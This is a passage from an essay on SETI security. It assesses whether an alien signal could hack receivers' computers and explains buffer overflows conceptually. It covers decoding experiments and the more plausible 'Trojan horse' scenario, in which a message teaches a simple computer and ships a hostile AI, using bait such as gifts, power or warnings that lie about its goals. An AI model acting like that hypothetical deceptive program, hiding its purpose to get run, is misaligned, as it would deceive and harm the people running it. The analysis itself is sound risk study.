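Follow-up observations after a detection would not use the filter. In Garrett's description, astronomers might first notice structure that a plain tone would not have, such as modulation or a regular framing pattern. They would then recover a string of symbols, and decode or interpret it only later. A strong, narrow signal might turn out to have a weaker, broader one beside it that only a more sensitive instrument can detect. What had looked like a beacon for months could then prove to be rich in information. Promising structure could also turn out to be an equipment fault or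 interference from Earth.

This makes Carrigan's decontamination harder to arrange, because there may be no clear moment to begin it. Other observatories need the signal's position and frequency to confirm the detection, and after an announcement anyone with a suitable telescope can record the signal. Garrett expects that in most realistic cases the raw data, or the means of getting them, will be widely available before anyone understands what they contain. A rule that applied only once somebody found a message would take effect too late, so Carrigan was right to want the precautions in place beforehand, even if he was wrong about the screensavers.

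### Breaking in through a buffer

If the astronomers recorded every bit of the message correctly, could the message take over their computer while they were only storing or analysing it?

According to Turchin, programmers gave Carrigan two reasons why a signal could not infect a computer unaided. They said that computers keep data and programs in separate regions of memory, and that programming languages are such peculiar products of human technology that nobody could guess their structure blindly. Carrigan had expected something like the second reason. *The Ultimate Hacker* mentions the view that the oddities of our machines amount to "an impenetrable firewall", and suggests ways to test that view.

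The first reason is weaker than it sounds. Leech considers an attack called a buffer overflow, which turns data into a running program. Software that reads outside data sets aside a block of memory, the buffer, to hold it. If the buffer has room for 1,024 bytes and the program doesn't check how much data arrives, byte 1,025 and everything after it overwrite whatever comes next in memory. This often includes the return address, a number that determines where the processor continues after finishing its current task. An attacker can replace that number with the buffer's address, and the processor will then execute the attacker's data as instructions.

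Getting a computer to execute data as code was a common way to break into it in 2005, though newer processors can refuse to execute anything in a region marked as data. But attackers on Earth have usually read the target program's source code or taken a copy of it apart. Even when they know very little, they can try something, see how the machine responds and try again. A sender many light-years away can do none of this. Each attempt has to succeed completely, and the sender never finds out what happened.

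Leech makes several assumptions that favor the aliens. They know that humans use binary, that our bytes have eight bits (largely an accident, since it could easily have been seven or nine), that our addresses are 32 bits long, and roughly how our programs arrange their memory. Leech also assumes that the astronomers keep the telescope pointed at the source, record everything and give their software full control over the machine.

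The sender still needs to know how far the return address is from the buffer, and what lies in between. Leech supposes that radio astronomy software might have 10^8 different layouts. The sender also needs the address of the buffer, for which Leech allows about 10^9 possibilities. Only one combination works, so each attempt has about a 1 in 10^17 chance of success.

The shortest attempts are 256 bytes long. At 10 kilobytes per second, Leech's round figure for Carrigan's link, each takes about a fortieth of a second to send. Sending all 10^17 of them would take about 80 million years, though the sender could expect to succeed in half that time. The longest attempts Leech considers are 4,096 bytes, and sending all of those would take 16 times as long.

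Once the attacker has got the processor to read from the buffer, the buffer must contain a working program in the processor's own language, which the sender has never seen. Leech allows 400 bytes for a program that wipes a disk and another 400 for the part that spreads to other machines. Each byte can have any of 256 values, so there are 256^800 ways to fill 800 bytes. Leech puts this at roughly 10^2000, guesses that 10^9 of them would work, and calculates a final chance of about 10^-2008 per attempt.

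### Checking the arithmetic

The last figure is wrong, but correcting it does not make a successful attack more likely. 256^800 is about 10^1927, so with Leech's other assumptions unchanged, the chance per attempt is about 10^-1935.

Some of those assumptions also make an attack seem harder than it would be. A sender could repeat the same address many times in a row, so that one copy would probably be in the right place whatever the layout. That would remove most of the factor of 10^8. The guess of 10^9 working programs is probably also far too low. Slammer spread with 376 bytes. If a program that short were enough, the other 424 bytes could contain anything, and each working program would account for about 10^1021 of the possible sequences.

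Even so, the chance of producing one particular 376-byte program at random is about 1 in 10^905. A transmitter that had sent an 800-byte attempt every 0.08 seconds since the Big Bang would have made about 5 × 10^18 attempts by now, far too few to make success likely. The attack would still fail even if Leech were wrong by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

Intelligence would give a sender only a limited advantage over random guessing, because the missing facts are mostly conventions. Chip designers chose which number would mean "add" and which would mean "jump", and they could have chosen differently. A vastly superior mind could work out that Earth's computers must have some such instructions, but it would have to be told their numbers because it could not deduce them from mathematics or physics.

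Leech makes the same point about the internet. The worm has to send copies of itself in a form that other computers accept, and most of ours now use a set of rules called TCP/IP. Several rival systems were in wide use until fairly recently, and one of them might have become the standard instead. Security experts usually despise "security through obscurity", the hope that attackers won't know how a system works. Leech shares their low opinion, but is amused that obscurity works almost perfectly against aliens.

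### What a distant sender could know

The remaining possibility is that the aliens have learned about Earth's computers. Carrigan noted in 2003 that some 400 stars lie within 50 light-years, about as far as Earth's early broadcasts had travelled, and suggested that a civilisation among them might already have answered. But an answer would also need time to travel, so by 2003 one could have arrived from no more than about 25 light-years away. A sphere of that radius has an eighth of the volume and would hold perhaps 50 stars.

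After Hippke and Learned's paper came out in 2018, Shostak used the same kind of reasoning against it in a column for the SETI Institute. He wrote that aliens more than 40 light-years away would not yet know that we have personal computers, and that those more than 80 light-years away would not know that we have computers at all.

The objection is about twice as strong as Shostak made it, since the virus must also travel back to Earth. A virus that arrived in 2026 and drew on knowledge of the first personal computers, from the late 1970s, could not have come from much more than 24 light-years away, and it would be about half a century out of date. Even a virus from Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, would rely on information more than eight years old by the time it arrived. Broadcasts also contain very little of the technical information needed to write a virus, such as the layout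 of a computer's memory.

Milan Ćirković of the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade told io9 that the more specialised a virus is, the more effective it is. An alien virus, written without knowledge of our machines, would have to be "general to a fantastic degree" to get into our networks. Ćirković still took the danger more seriously than Siemion did, and wanted to disconnect SETI's equipment from everyone else's computers.

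The argument from distance has one exception, which is a probe already in the solar system. Hippke and Learned mention that a message might come from such a probe, an idea the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell proposed in 1960. The probe could listen to modern transmissions with a delay of hours at most. Unlike Leech's sender, it could send something, watch for a reaction and try again.

But Siemion pointed out that aliens who understood our technology that well would do better to attack the thousands of satellite ground stations, or the billions of mobile phones that are always searching for a signal from a mast, than radio telescopes. Closing down SETI would not protect any of these. A virus that needs no human help is therefore practically impossible if the sender is far away, and otherwise has very little to do with SETI.

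In 2006, a reader of Centauri Dreams concluded from this that if astronomers found a signal that worked as a computer virus, it would be strong evidence that the signal did not come from aliens. A person who knew our machines would be much more likely to have written it.

### The attack that needs help

The same reader regretted that Carrigan had described the danger in terms of viruses, because a Trojan horse message makes much more sense. The enormous numbers in Leech's calculation all come from having to guess how an unknown machine works, and a message that describes its own computer removes the need to guess.

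Carrigan's second paper had moved some way towards this version. According to Turchin's summary, it suggests that a signal may contain bait that leads people to build something dangerous from the designs in the message. Carrigan still believed that a virus might infect a computer without human help, arguing that it is possible to study the text of an unfamiliar program and work out what its commands mean. But this argument fits an attack that relies on human help better, because the aliens have no text of ours to study, while the receivers would have the alien program and every reason to work out its commands.

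Running the program would also remove the sender's greatest handicap, which is that a virus sent by radio gets no feedback. A running program can test its surroundings and change its approach when something fails, so an attack on the host computer that would be hopeless from 500 light-years away might become an ordinary problem in computer security. How serious that problem is depends on what the program can do and how well the receivers have isolated it, and Leech's paper doesn't establish either.

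Schneier returned to the subject when Hippke and Learned's paper appeared, remarking only that "we're more likely to be enslaved by malicious AIs" (*Malware from Space*, 2018). This comparison may well be right, but Hippke and Learned's main example is itself an AI that arrives with friendly instructions for running it. Cooper's article makes a more useful distinction, treating alien computer viruses as very unlikely to work and a downloaded AI as a far greater risk.

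Shostak also doubts the Trojan horse, but for a different reason. He thinks we would find a real message about as hard to understand as Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer, would have found a digital television signal. But the designers of digital television were not trying to reach Marconi, while a sender who wanted strangers to run a program could begin with lessons in how to read the message.

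## How a message could explain a computer and its program to strangers

The sender could make those lessons much shorter by describing a machine far simpler than a modern processor, which has billions of transistors. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described a kind of imaginary computer whose whole design fits in a small table, and showed that some machines of this kind can imitate all the others.

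A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares and a head that reads and writes one square at a time. A table of rules determines what the head does. The machine below adds 1 to a binary number, and its head starts on the last digit.

| The head reads | It writes | Then it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | moves one square left and consults the table again |
| 0 | 1 | stops |
| a blank | 1 | stops |

Suppose the tape holds 1011, which is eleven in binary. The head reads the last 1, changes it to 0 and moves left. It finds another 1 and does the same. Then it finds a 0, changes it to 1 and stops, leaving 1100, which is twelve.

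A person could run this machine with a pencil, and a laptop could run it by keeping the tape in memory and looking up a rule at each step.

More capable machines have several internal states, with separate rules for each. Turing saw that a table of rules is a string of symbols, so one machine can have another machine's table on its tape. If its own rules make it find the entry that applies and carry it out, it will imitate the other machine. A machine that can do this with any table is universal. In 1962 Marvin Minsky found a universal machine with only seven states and four symbols. Its table has 28 entries of six bits each (two for the symbol to write, one for the direction and three for the next state), or 168 bits in total. Even a transmitter sending 100 bits per second could send the table in less than two seconds.

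Turchin makes the point more loosely, writing that the Turing machine has six commands and a related design, the Wang machine, only four. He is right that universal Turing machines can be tiny, but "Turing machine" names a whole family, and most members, like the one above, do a single job.

He also expects code for such a machine to be easy to recognise even without a description of the machine. That is doubtful, because the same string of bits could be part of a picture, or a program that does different things on different machines. Computers on Earth are universal, so they could run the program, but the receivers would first have to learn which machine to imitate.

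Very simple machines are also very slow, so Turchin suggests sending the program in two stages. A short loader runs on the simple machine and sets up a faster one, which runs the rest of the program.

### Turchin's message, stage by stage

Turchin first proposed a complete message of this kind in 2008 and published the journal version in 2018. The message starts with a beacon, perhaps a star inside a Dyson sphere, which is a swarm of structures that captures the star's light. Astronomers might notice such an object from thousands of light-years away, or even hundreds of millions, and would then point radio telescopes at it. They have already checked the star KIC 8462852 for radio signals, after it dimmed in a way nobody could explain.

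The weaker transmitter beside the beacon sends the data in a loop so that the receivers can correct errors by comparing passes. If noise flips one bit in a hundred at random, taking the majority of three passes reduces the errors to about 3 in 10,000. If the loop lasts a year, receiving three passes would take three years.

The stream begins with pictures. The sender scans each picture line by line, as early television did, and ends every line with one fixed pattern and every picture with another. Receivers who notice a pattern recurring at equal intervals can cut the stream there and stack the pieces to rebuild the picture. Turchin thinks almost any creature able to build a radio would understand pictures, because eyes have evolved independently 50 to 100 times on Earth.

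The message then shows photographs of electronic parts, such as transistors, capacitors and resistors, each with a symbol beside it. Once the receivers know the symbols, they can read a circuit diagram for a simple computer. The program follows, possibly on a separate frequency, and the receivers run it on a software simulation of the computer.

The photographs are the weakest stage. Most transistors on Earth are too small to see, and a photograph of a larger one mainly shows its plastic case. Even an alien engineer who understood electricity perfectly could not tell from the case what was inside. Turchin nevertheless writes that there is "no doubt" the receivers will recognise the pictures.

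A sender would do better to show how a part behaves. Take a logic gate with two inputs, whose output is 0 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Four short lines are enough to describe it:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Engineers call this gate NAND, and they can build any other logic gate out of copies of it. A sender who started with NAND could leave out the photographs, and perhaps the circuit diagram too. Turchin thinks the attack strictly requires only the program, and that the rest of the message is there to explain it or to make people want to run it.

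### Messages built as programs

Paul Fitzpatrick, then at MIT, wrote a message called CosmicOS that works in roughly this way. It starts with mathematics and logic, uses them to explain a programming language, and then presents programs in that language. According to CosmicOS's *Coding for contact*, the message uses four basic symbols and is 303,242 symbols long. At two bits per symbol, that is about 76 kilobytes, which would take about an hour and forty minutes to transmit at 100 bits per second. One later lesson introduces a Turing machine, with a demonstration that adds 1, and another simulates logic gates.

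The transmitted version uses numbers in place of the words and symbols a human programmer would use. In an example from CosmicOS (2014), the statement (= 20 (+ 5 15)) becomes (2 20 (10 5 15)). The first number inside each pair of brackets refers to a slot in memory. Slot 2 holds a test for equality, and slot 10 holds addition. Receivers do not need to know the word "plus" or the plus sign, but they have to work out from examples what slot 10 does.

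Fitzpatrick got the idea from *Lincos*, a 1960 book in which the mathematician Hans Freudenthal designed a language for talking to aliens. Freudenthal conveyed some of the vaguer ideas through imaginary characters who discuss mathematics. In another post, CosmicOS (2014), Fitzpatrick recalls wondering what conversations about programs could convey. The project description distributed with the CosmicOS code gives two examples. The sender transmits a circuit simulator instead of only showing some circuits, so that receivers can try out their own. To explain movement through space, the sender transmits a small adventure game in which a character walks from room to room.

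In *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, the communication systems engineer Brian McConnell (2021) proposes teaching a similar language through puzzles with one unknown. In "2 ? 2 = 4", the unknown symbol could mean addition or multiplication, but "1 ? 2 = 3" rules out multiplication, and a few more lines leave little doubt. The sender would teach the other operations the same way, including comparing two numbers, choosing between two actions, storing a value and defining a new function, for a total of about fifteen symbols.

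McConnell thinks a sender would include programs for practical reasons, partly because they make compression possible. A 27-megabyte raw photograph of the whole Earth shrinks to 0.4 megabytes as a low-quality JPEG. Strangers could not unpack such a file unaided, so the sender should include the procedure. The sender should also include the best methods of correcting errors, because asking for a repeat would take years.

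Programs can also describe things that would take up enormous space as text. McConnell estimates that a simulation of the 1,000 most significant objects in a solar system, with their starting positions and speeds, would need less than 100 kilobytes. A table of the same objects' daily positions for a century, at the same precision, would need almost 900 megabytes and would cover only that century. A receiver could also change the simulation and see the results at once, which avoids the worst problem of interstellar conversation, the wait of years for a reply.

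McConnell's most important observation for a SETI attack is that receivers who know the basic operations can run a program of any complexity without understanding it, just as people open JPEG files every day without knowing how the compression works. The third condition of an attack, that the receivers can decode the program, is therefore easier to meet than it sounds, because they only have to decode a language of fifteen symbols. McConnell sees the danger in this and advises caution about where an alien AI could run.

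One reader of McConnell's essay, who had worked as a scientific programmer for more than 13 years, had often struggled to understand colleagues' recent code and thought that alien software would be hopeless. Another reader replied that security researchers regularly work out what malware does, without its source code and against its authors' wishes. The first reader's experience is a good reason to doubt that anyone could check an alien program for hidden purposes, but a weaker reason to doubt that anyone could run it.

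### Finding the shape of a picture

A picture sent by radio arrives as one long line of bits, and the receivers have to work out the picture's width. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo telescope to transmit a picture of 1,679 bits. They chose that number because it is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, so the bits can form only two rectangles. Arranged in 23 columns, the bits show a human figure, a DNA molecule and the telescope, while 73 columns produce a meaningless pattern.

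Zenil, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction*, looked for the picture's width without relying on the prime factors. Their program arranges the bits at different widths and estimates how short a description of each result could be. The estimate dropped sharply at 23 columns, the right width, because the parts of each shape then line up from row to row, and a more regular picture has a shorter description. Mahon (2025), in *Local Compositional Complexity*, found the correct proportions with a different measure, which gives low scores to both random noise and simple repetition. Mahon has no proof that meaningless data would never score high.

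The method turned out to be delicate. *Reconstruction of Geometric and Structural Aspects of Undeciphered Messages by Information-theoretic Methods* (Zenil and Uthamacumaran, 2026) reports a later test in which the raw score picked a width of 11 instead of the correct 23. It picked 23 only after a correction for the shapes of the different rectangles. The correct width came first in 42 per cent of trials with 5 per cent of the bits flipped, and in 18 per cent with 10 per cent flipped. A sender could spare the receivers most of this trouble by repeating the message and marking the end of every line.

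Even a perfect method of this kind finds only the message's layout. Zenil and colleagues think that the Arecibo pictures depend almost completely on human visual conventions, and that a receiver without those conventions would find the meaning essentially impossible to recognise. They also assume that the sender isn't trying to deceive the receiver. A SETI attack fits that assumption at this stage, because the attacker wants people to decode the program correctly and lies only about its purpose.

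### Practice on human volunteers

Frank Drake tested an early picture message in 1962 on nine people who had attended the first SETI conference. One of them, Bernard Oliver, evidently worked out that it was an image, because he replied with a string of bits that formed a picture of an olive in a Martini glass. An electronics engineer who saw the message in a magazine for amateur code breakers solved it about a year later.

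The internet allowed a much larger test. On 26 April 2016 the astronomer René Heller posted 1,902,341 ones and zeros on Twitter and Facebook, and asked people to imagine that the message came from a star 50 light-years away. Its length is the product of three primes, 7 × 359 × 757 (Heller 2017, *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media*). The bits form seven pages, each 359 pixels wide and 757 high. The first page is a frame showing the page size, the second counts from 0 to 756 in binary, and the third lists the first 757 prime numbers. The other four are pictures: a wave, an alien, the sender's telescope, and a group of astronomical bodies.

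Each picture has a length and a time above it, in units that Heller derived from constants of nature. The alien, for example, is 2.45 metres tall and lives for 180 years. Heller's units differed from the ones physicists normally use by a factor of about 2.5. Most participants still got the right sizes despite a wrong assumption about the units, because the page with the wave also gave the scale in a second form, using the signal's own wavelength.

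The first solutions arrived within a day. By the deadline of 3 June, Heller had received 305 replies, and 66 were correct. The successful entrants included two school students. Only about half of the correct solutions were fully independent, because people had discussed the puzzle online. Someone also posted a spoiler on 7 May, the day Heller released hints that included the three prime factors. Nobody knows how many people tried and gave up. Heller had also asked six questions, starting with how tall the aliens were, and these gave away a good deal about what the pictures would show.

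A Sign in Space, a project led by the artist Daniela de Paulis, was harder and more realistic. In May 2023 a European Space Agency (ESA) spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a message to Earth, and the public got the raw radio recordings. According to ESA, an online community of 5,000 people extracted the message in ten days. They named it the Starmap because it looked like white dots scattered on a black background. De Paulis received the solution on 7 June 2024 from Ken Chaffin, a retired software developer, and his daughter Keli.

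The message began with a header that described a rule for moving the dots. The rule divides the picture into blocks of two by two pixels. If a block contains exactly one dot, the dot moves anticlockwise to the next corner, and all other blocks stay the same. The grid of blocks then shifts diagonally by one pixel, and the process repeats. In Ken Chaffin's account, published by the SETI Institute, the 625 dots formed diagrams of five amino acids after 6,625 rounds. The picture lasted a single frame, about a tenth of a second, before the dots scattered again.

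So the message was a very small program, and nobody could see the picture without running it. Chaffin ran it in a simulator he had built with a video game engine. This was safe because the rule could only move dots.

The project's designers confirmed that the amino acids were the intended image, but people have not agreed on what it means. Green Bank Observatory reports that de Paulis wanted the message to have several interpretations, so the disagreement is weak evidence of how clear a sender could be. Still, it shows that people can decode a message correctly without learning the sender's intentions. ESA's account of the project leaves open whether the message is peaceful or a recipe for destruction.

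The closest test of a message that carries a substantial program was a programming competition. According to *ICFP Programming Contest 2020*, it ran for 72 hours in July 2020, and its organisers invented an astronomer who needed help with signals from space. The participants' joint record, Message From Space, has 42 steps, which begin with numbers and arithmetic, go on to functions and lists, and end with a program called Galaxy. One early transmission counted down from 4 to 0, followed by the symbols for 1, 2 and 3, each with an extra pixel at the bottom left. Message From Space's *#3. Negative Numbers* records that a participant concluded the pixel was a minus sign.

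The teams worked out the language, wrote software to run it, and ran Galaxy. The language included an operation for sending data and receiving a reply, and the organisers provided a connection for it. Their success is encouraging for anyone who wants to send a program to strangers. But the contest is a regular event for functional programming enthusiasts, and many of the operations would have been familiar to many entrants, because they were standard tools of that field under new symbols, such as those for building and splitting lists.

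### Minds with nothing in common

Humans wrote all of these messages, which limits what the tests can show. Heller concedes that a blind test is impossible on Earth, because modern communications have left no two human cultures with independent astronomy. The Chaffins could recognise amino acids because chemists on Earth draw molecules in a particular way, and an alien chemist might draw them differently. The participants also knew that a solution existed, whereas a real message might have no single correct reading.

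A deeper objection is that minds without a shared history might not share symbols, pictures or even mathematics. Heller calls this the incommensurability problem and notes that a sender cannot know whether the receivers use symbols at all. Creatures that sense the world mainly by smell or electric fields might find it strange to arrange bits in a rectangle. *A Firefly-inspired Model for Deciphering the Alien* (2025) starts from similar doubts. It looks for the structure of communication, as biologists can with other species, without assuming anything about its meaning.

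Human writing gives this objection some support. Nobody can read the Phaistos Disc, a clay object from Bronze Age Crete with signs stamped in a spiral, although its makers had human eyes, hands and brains. When Zenil and Uthamacumaran trained a program on one side of the disc, it found 16 of the 29 dividers between groups of signs on the other, where chance would give about seven. The program detected real structure, but this brings us no closer to knowing what the signs mean. But whoever made the disc wasn't trying to teach its script to strangers.

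A sender who wants to be understood can make the lessons easier. The Cosmic Call, a message that humans sent to nearby stars in 1999 and 2003, used symbols designed to stay recognizable even if some bits were wrong. With ordinary numerals, Smithsonian Magazine explains, a single wrong bit could turn an 8 into a 0. In CosmicOS's *A question of character* (2014), Fitzpatrick suggests also giving each symbol a distinctive sound that receivers could pick out in the raw recording. A sender can also teach the same idea in several ways, so that a receiver who doesn't understand the pictures can start with arithmetic.

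A program needs less common ground than a story or a picture does. To follow McConnell's puzzles, receivers must be able to tell symbols apart, notice repetition and count, and anyone who has built a radio telescope and a computer can do that. If they misunderstand an operation, later examples will come out wrong and they can find the mistake, whereas a picture of an amino acid gives them no such way to check their interpretation.

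Humans use symbols, pictures and computers, so the objection about alien ways of thinking holds only if the sender would not think of receivers like us. Turchin expects an experienced attacker to have learned from earlier successes which kinds of civilisation are most common, and to write for them. This is possible, but the first attack would have to succeed without such experience, and news of each result would take as long to come back as the message took to go out. Turchin's argument also assumes that humans resemble the earlier victims. Alien ways of thinking therefore probably reduce the number of senders who could attack us, but they offer no protection against a sender whose earlier experience happens to apply to us.

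### AI as the decoder

AI systems would make some of this work much easier. Garrett notes that machine learning is already good at recognising how an unfamiliar radio signal has been modulated, which is a well-defined problem. He also thinks large language models might make decoding easier than people have supposed. McConnell expected anyone with an internet connection to be able to join in, and such models would make those amateurs far more capable.

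Garrett warns against assuming that a system good at finding structure in a message will also be good at working out what it means. Models trained only on human languages, mathematics and images may identify familiar things that aren't in the data, and their translations could be fluent and consistent but wrong. Scientists could test any claims about nature in the message, but that might take years, and in the meantime rival groups would be under pressure to act on whichever interpretation they had.

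A misreading of a program is easier to notice, because a wrong guess about the language will usually make the program fail. But an AI system asked to get a damaged or half-understood program running might fill the gaps with its own code. The program might then run well, and nobody would know how much of it came from the aliens.

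## Why the receivers might run the program, and whether quarantine would hold

Receivers who can run an alien program will have put a great deal of work into decoding it, and they will want to see what it does. They will probably also have heard that running it could be a mistake. Turchin expects the sender to prepare for this hesitation by including bait, meaning a reason to build the computer, run the program and give it data about the outside world.

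### Four kinds of bait

The simplest bait is an offer of help. The sender says openly that the program is an AI, describes it as a gift that will solve medical and energy problems, and lies only about its goals. In an early version of the argument, Turchin adds that society might come to depend on the program before it turned hostile. Receivers would find such an offer hard to test, because a patient attacker would provide a working cure just as a friendly sender would. The officials in *A for Andromeda* made the mistake of treating the enzyme as evidence that the sender was friendly.

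The sender might instead promise power over the other recipients. Everyone who decodes the message gets the same promise, so it can't come true for all of them. Recipients who realize this may still feel pressure to run the program, because even a government with no wish to rule the world may worry about a rival that does. Turchin expects the recipients to race each other and neglect their precautions.

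A warning could also persuade the receivers. The senders could claim that an enemy civilisation threatens humanity and invite humans to join a "Galactic Alliance", which would require building an installation from the plans in the message. Nobody on Earth could check the story. Any urgency should arouse suspicion, though, because a warning from 500 light-years away is already 500 years old when it arrives, and a few more years of study would add little to the delay.

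The least dramatic of the four baits is access to a galactic network. The senders say that humanity needs a more powerful receiver, which includes computers, to connect to the network and use its databases. This bait may be the most effective, because building the receiver looks like the next step in reading the message. Engineers who would refuse to run an alien mind might well install one if they thought it was a decoder.

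Turchin's early version replaces the network with a different offer. The senders say that messages are the most efficient way to explore the universe, and ask the receivers to create an AI that will study Earth and report back. Scientists might find this easy to believe because they would do roughly the same. Turchin also imagines a message that seems meant for somebody else. People who think they have intercepted it may drop their guard, since nobody appears to be trying to persuade them.

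Any of these offers could be genuine, as Turchin accepts, so the receivers could not dismiss them all as certain lies.

### One group is enough

In his early version, Turchin worries less about the bait than about the number of independent groups that would know the message. Most people would see the danger of running alien code, but he expects that if tens of thousands had the program, one of them would run it out of curiosity. He compares this to what the computer scientist Bill Joy called "knowledge of mass destruction", where information is the only scarce ingredient.

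If N groups decide separately, and each has the same chance p of running the program, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If 1,000 groups each independently had a 1 per cent chance of running the program, the chance that all of them would refrain would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. The chance that at least one would run it would therefore be about 99.996 per cent. With only 69 groups, it would still be about 50 per cent.

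The groups need not be selfish or reckless for this to happen. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider agents who all want what is best for everyone but estimate the value of an action with some random error. If the action's harm equals the typical size of those errors, a single agent will mistake it for a good idea about 16 per cent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 50 per cent, and one is enough for the action to go ahead, even if the average estimate is sensible.

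Bostrom and colleagues give real cases. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia before 1859, when the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided not to reveal it. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

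The near-certainty in the example applies only once many groups have a program they can run. It also depends on the number of groups and each group's chance of running the program, and nobody knows either number. If each of the 1,000 groups had a 1 in 10,000 chance, the chance that at least one would run it would be about 10 per cent. Turchin (2008), in *Is SETI dangerous?*, does not insist that a SETI attack is inevitable.

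The number of groups able to run the program would depend partly on its size. A seed AI of a few hundred kilobytes might start on any laptop, so almost anyone could try it. If the program needed a data centre, perhaps only 30 states and companies could run it, and if each had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 26 per cent. Turchin's argument is therefore strongest for small programs, which a sender with a slow link would have to use.

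### When the groups think alike

The formula also assumes that each group decides independently, but real groups would study the same message, read the same warnings and perhaps consult the same few AI systems. The table shows how much this assumption matters. In every row there are 1,000 groups, and the average chance that a given group runs the program is 1 per cent.

| How the groups decide | Chance for each group | Chance that at least one runs it |
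|---|---|---|
| Each decides independently | 1% | 99.996% |
| The message looks dangerous to all of them (9 chances in 10) or tempting to all of them (1 in 10) | 0.001% if dangerous, 10% if tempting | 11% |
| All follow one shared judgement | 1% | 1% |

If the average chance that a group runs the program is 1 per cent, the chance that at least one group runs it could be almost anything from 1 per cent upwards. A better estimate would require knowing how the least cautious groups differ from the rest, and whether a good argument against running the program would reach them.

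Shared information can also mislead every group in the same way. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, groups are as likely to underestimate an action's value as to overestimate it. But a single message designed as bait would lead all its readers to overestimate the value of running the program, so it could make every group more likely to run it.

Turchin is probably right about a public message that ordinary computers can run, despite the flaw in the arithmetic. Among tens of thousands of people, some would ignore expert advice, and Turchin's early version allows for volunteers who want to help the invaders. If only a few large organisations could run the program, the assumption of independence probably exaggerates the danger, because those organisations have expert advisers and watch one another closely.

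Bostrom and colleagues suggest a way for well-meaning groups to correct for the problem. Each group should ask what it would believe if every other group had considered the same question and declined, because only then does its own decision change the outcome. In one of their examples, an agent acting alone should go ahead whenever it estimates a benefit above zero, but if there are four agents, each should go ahead only if its estimate exceeds the typical error.

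They also recommend that groups share their data and reasoning, but note that sometimes disclosure itself is the danger. This could easily be true of an alien program, since any group sent a copy for a second opinion could also run it. None of this advice would restrain somebody who wanted the power the message offered.

### Rivals who do not trust each other

Fear of a rival could lead even a cautious group to run the program. In Turchin's example, the world learns that one country has received a message from the Andromeda Galaxy. Other countries rush to build radio telescopes and find that the message offers omnipotence to anyone who cooperates. The first country swears not to run the code and begs the others not to either. In the early version, the others conclude from this that the first country already has the advantage and wants to keep it from them.

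Bostrom and colleagues recount a similar decision by the physicist Joseph Rotblat about the atomic bomb. In 1939 Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set off the British project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

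A government that expects its rival to run the program gains little safety by refraining, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the program is hostile, that running a hostile program once is enough to ruin everyone, and that the government thinks its rival is 90 per cent likely to run it. If the government runs the program, the risk of ruin is 10 per cent. If it refrains, the risk is still 9 per cent (0.9 × 0.1), and there is an 81 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.9) that the rival alone will have a friendly alien AI. If the government were sure that its rival would refrain, refraining would remove the whole 10 per cent risk.

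In 2020 Ken Wisian, a geophysicist and retired US Air Force major general, and John Traphagan, his colleague at the University of Texas at Austin, argued in the journal *Space Policy* that passive SETI could lead to war even if the aliens did nothing. A state might hope to dominate the world with knowledge that nobody else had. Wisian reasons that receiving and answering a signal from another star requires a large, complicated facility with specialised staff, and he supposes that the world has about a dozen. American and allied planners had many more critical sites to attack in Iraq, so a superpower might think it could protect its own access and cut off everyone else's. Wisian and Traphagan recommend that observatories learn from the security at nuclear and biological weapons facilities, and that the scientists and their families be protected.

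Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, reply that no state could keep such a monopoly for long. Large radio telescopes are expensive because they can point almost anywhere and cover a huge range of frequencies. Once astronomers know a signal's position and frequency, a much simpler receiver will do. Engineers could adapt satellite dishes for between tens of thousands and millions of dollars, combining several if the signal were weak. Jason Wright explains in The Planetary Society's *The Geopolitics of a Successful SETI Detection* (2022) that the signal would also reach the whole planet. A brief monopoly might be possible if the signal were so weak that only the largest telescopes could decode it, but Wright considers this unlikely.

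Wright and colleagues also doubt that the message would be of much immediate use. Medieval scholars given a textbook on nuclear weapons could have done nothing with it, because they lacked the physics and the industry. If a country were close enough to a breakthrough for a hint to make the difference, its rivals would probably be close too. Most of the stars that SETI searches are at least 200 light-years away, so if anyone asked the aliens for more help, an answer would take at least 400 years.

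These are good arguments about a message that contains knowledge, but several don't apply to a message that contains a program. The medieval scholars would have had to understand the textbook to use it, whereas people can run a program they don't understand. An AI running on Earth could also answer questions immediately, however far away its makers were. Wright and colleagues concede that advanced AI, like fusion power, might be a rare case in which alien insights gave the recipients a profound and lasting advantage. They add that humans would probably develop both technologies anyway, and that countries including the United States and China have agreed to share the results of their joint fusion project.

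Wright and colleagues object more convincingly to the security measures. Guards and secrecy at a telescope would lead outsiders to think the astronomers had found something important, and might provoke the espionage and conflict that Wisian and Traphagan fear. The secrecy would probably fail too, since even the design of nuclear weapons leaked within a few years. A state that kept a detection secret would also give up the prestige of announcing it. Wright and colleagues recommend publishing the data instead, so that no one has reason to suspect a monopoly on it.

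Garrett, who led the 2026 revision of the SETI community's principles, agrees that openness should remain the default, but thinks the debate about monopolies has left out a different kind of competition. Even if many parties received the same message, each could profit by being the first to decode and apply it. Large companies now have the computing power, AI systems and radio engineers to try, and some have networks of ground stations. They would have no obligation to disclose what they found. A fragment of the message about energy, materials or computing might be enormously valuable, and a race to exploit it would reward speed over accuracy.

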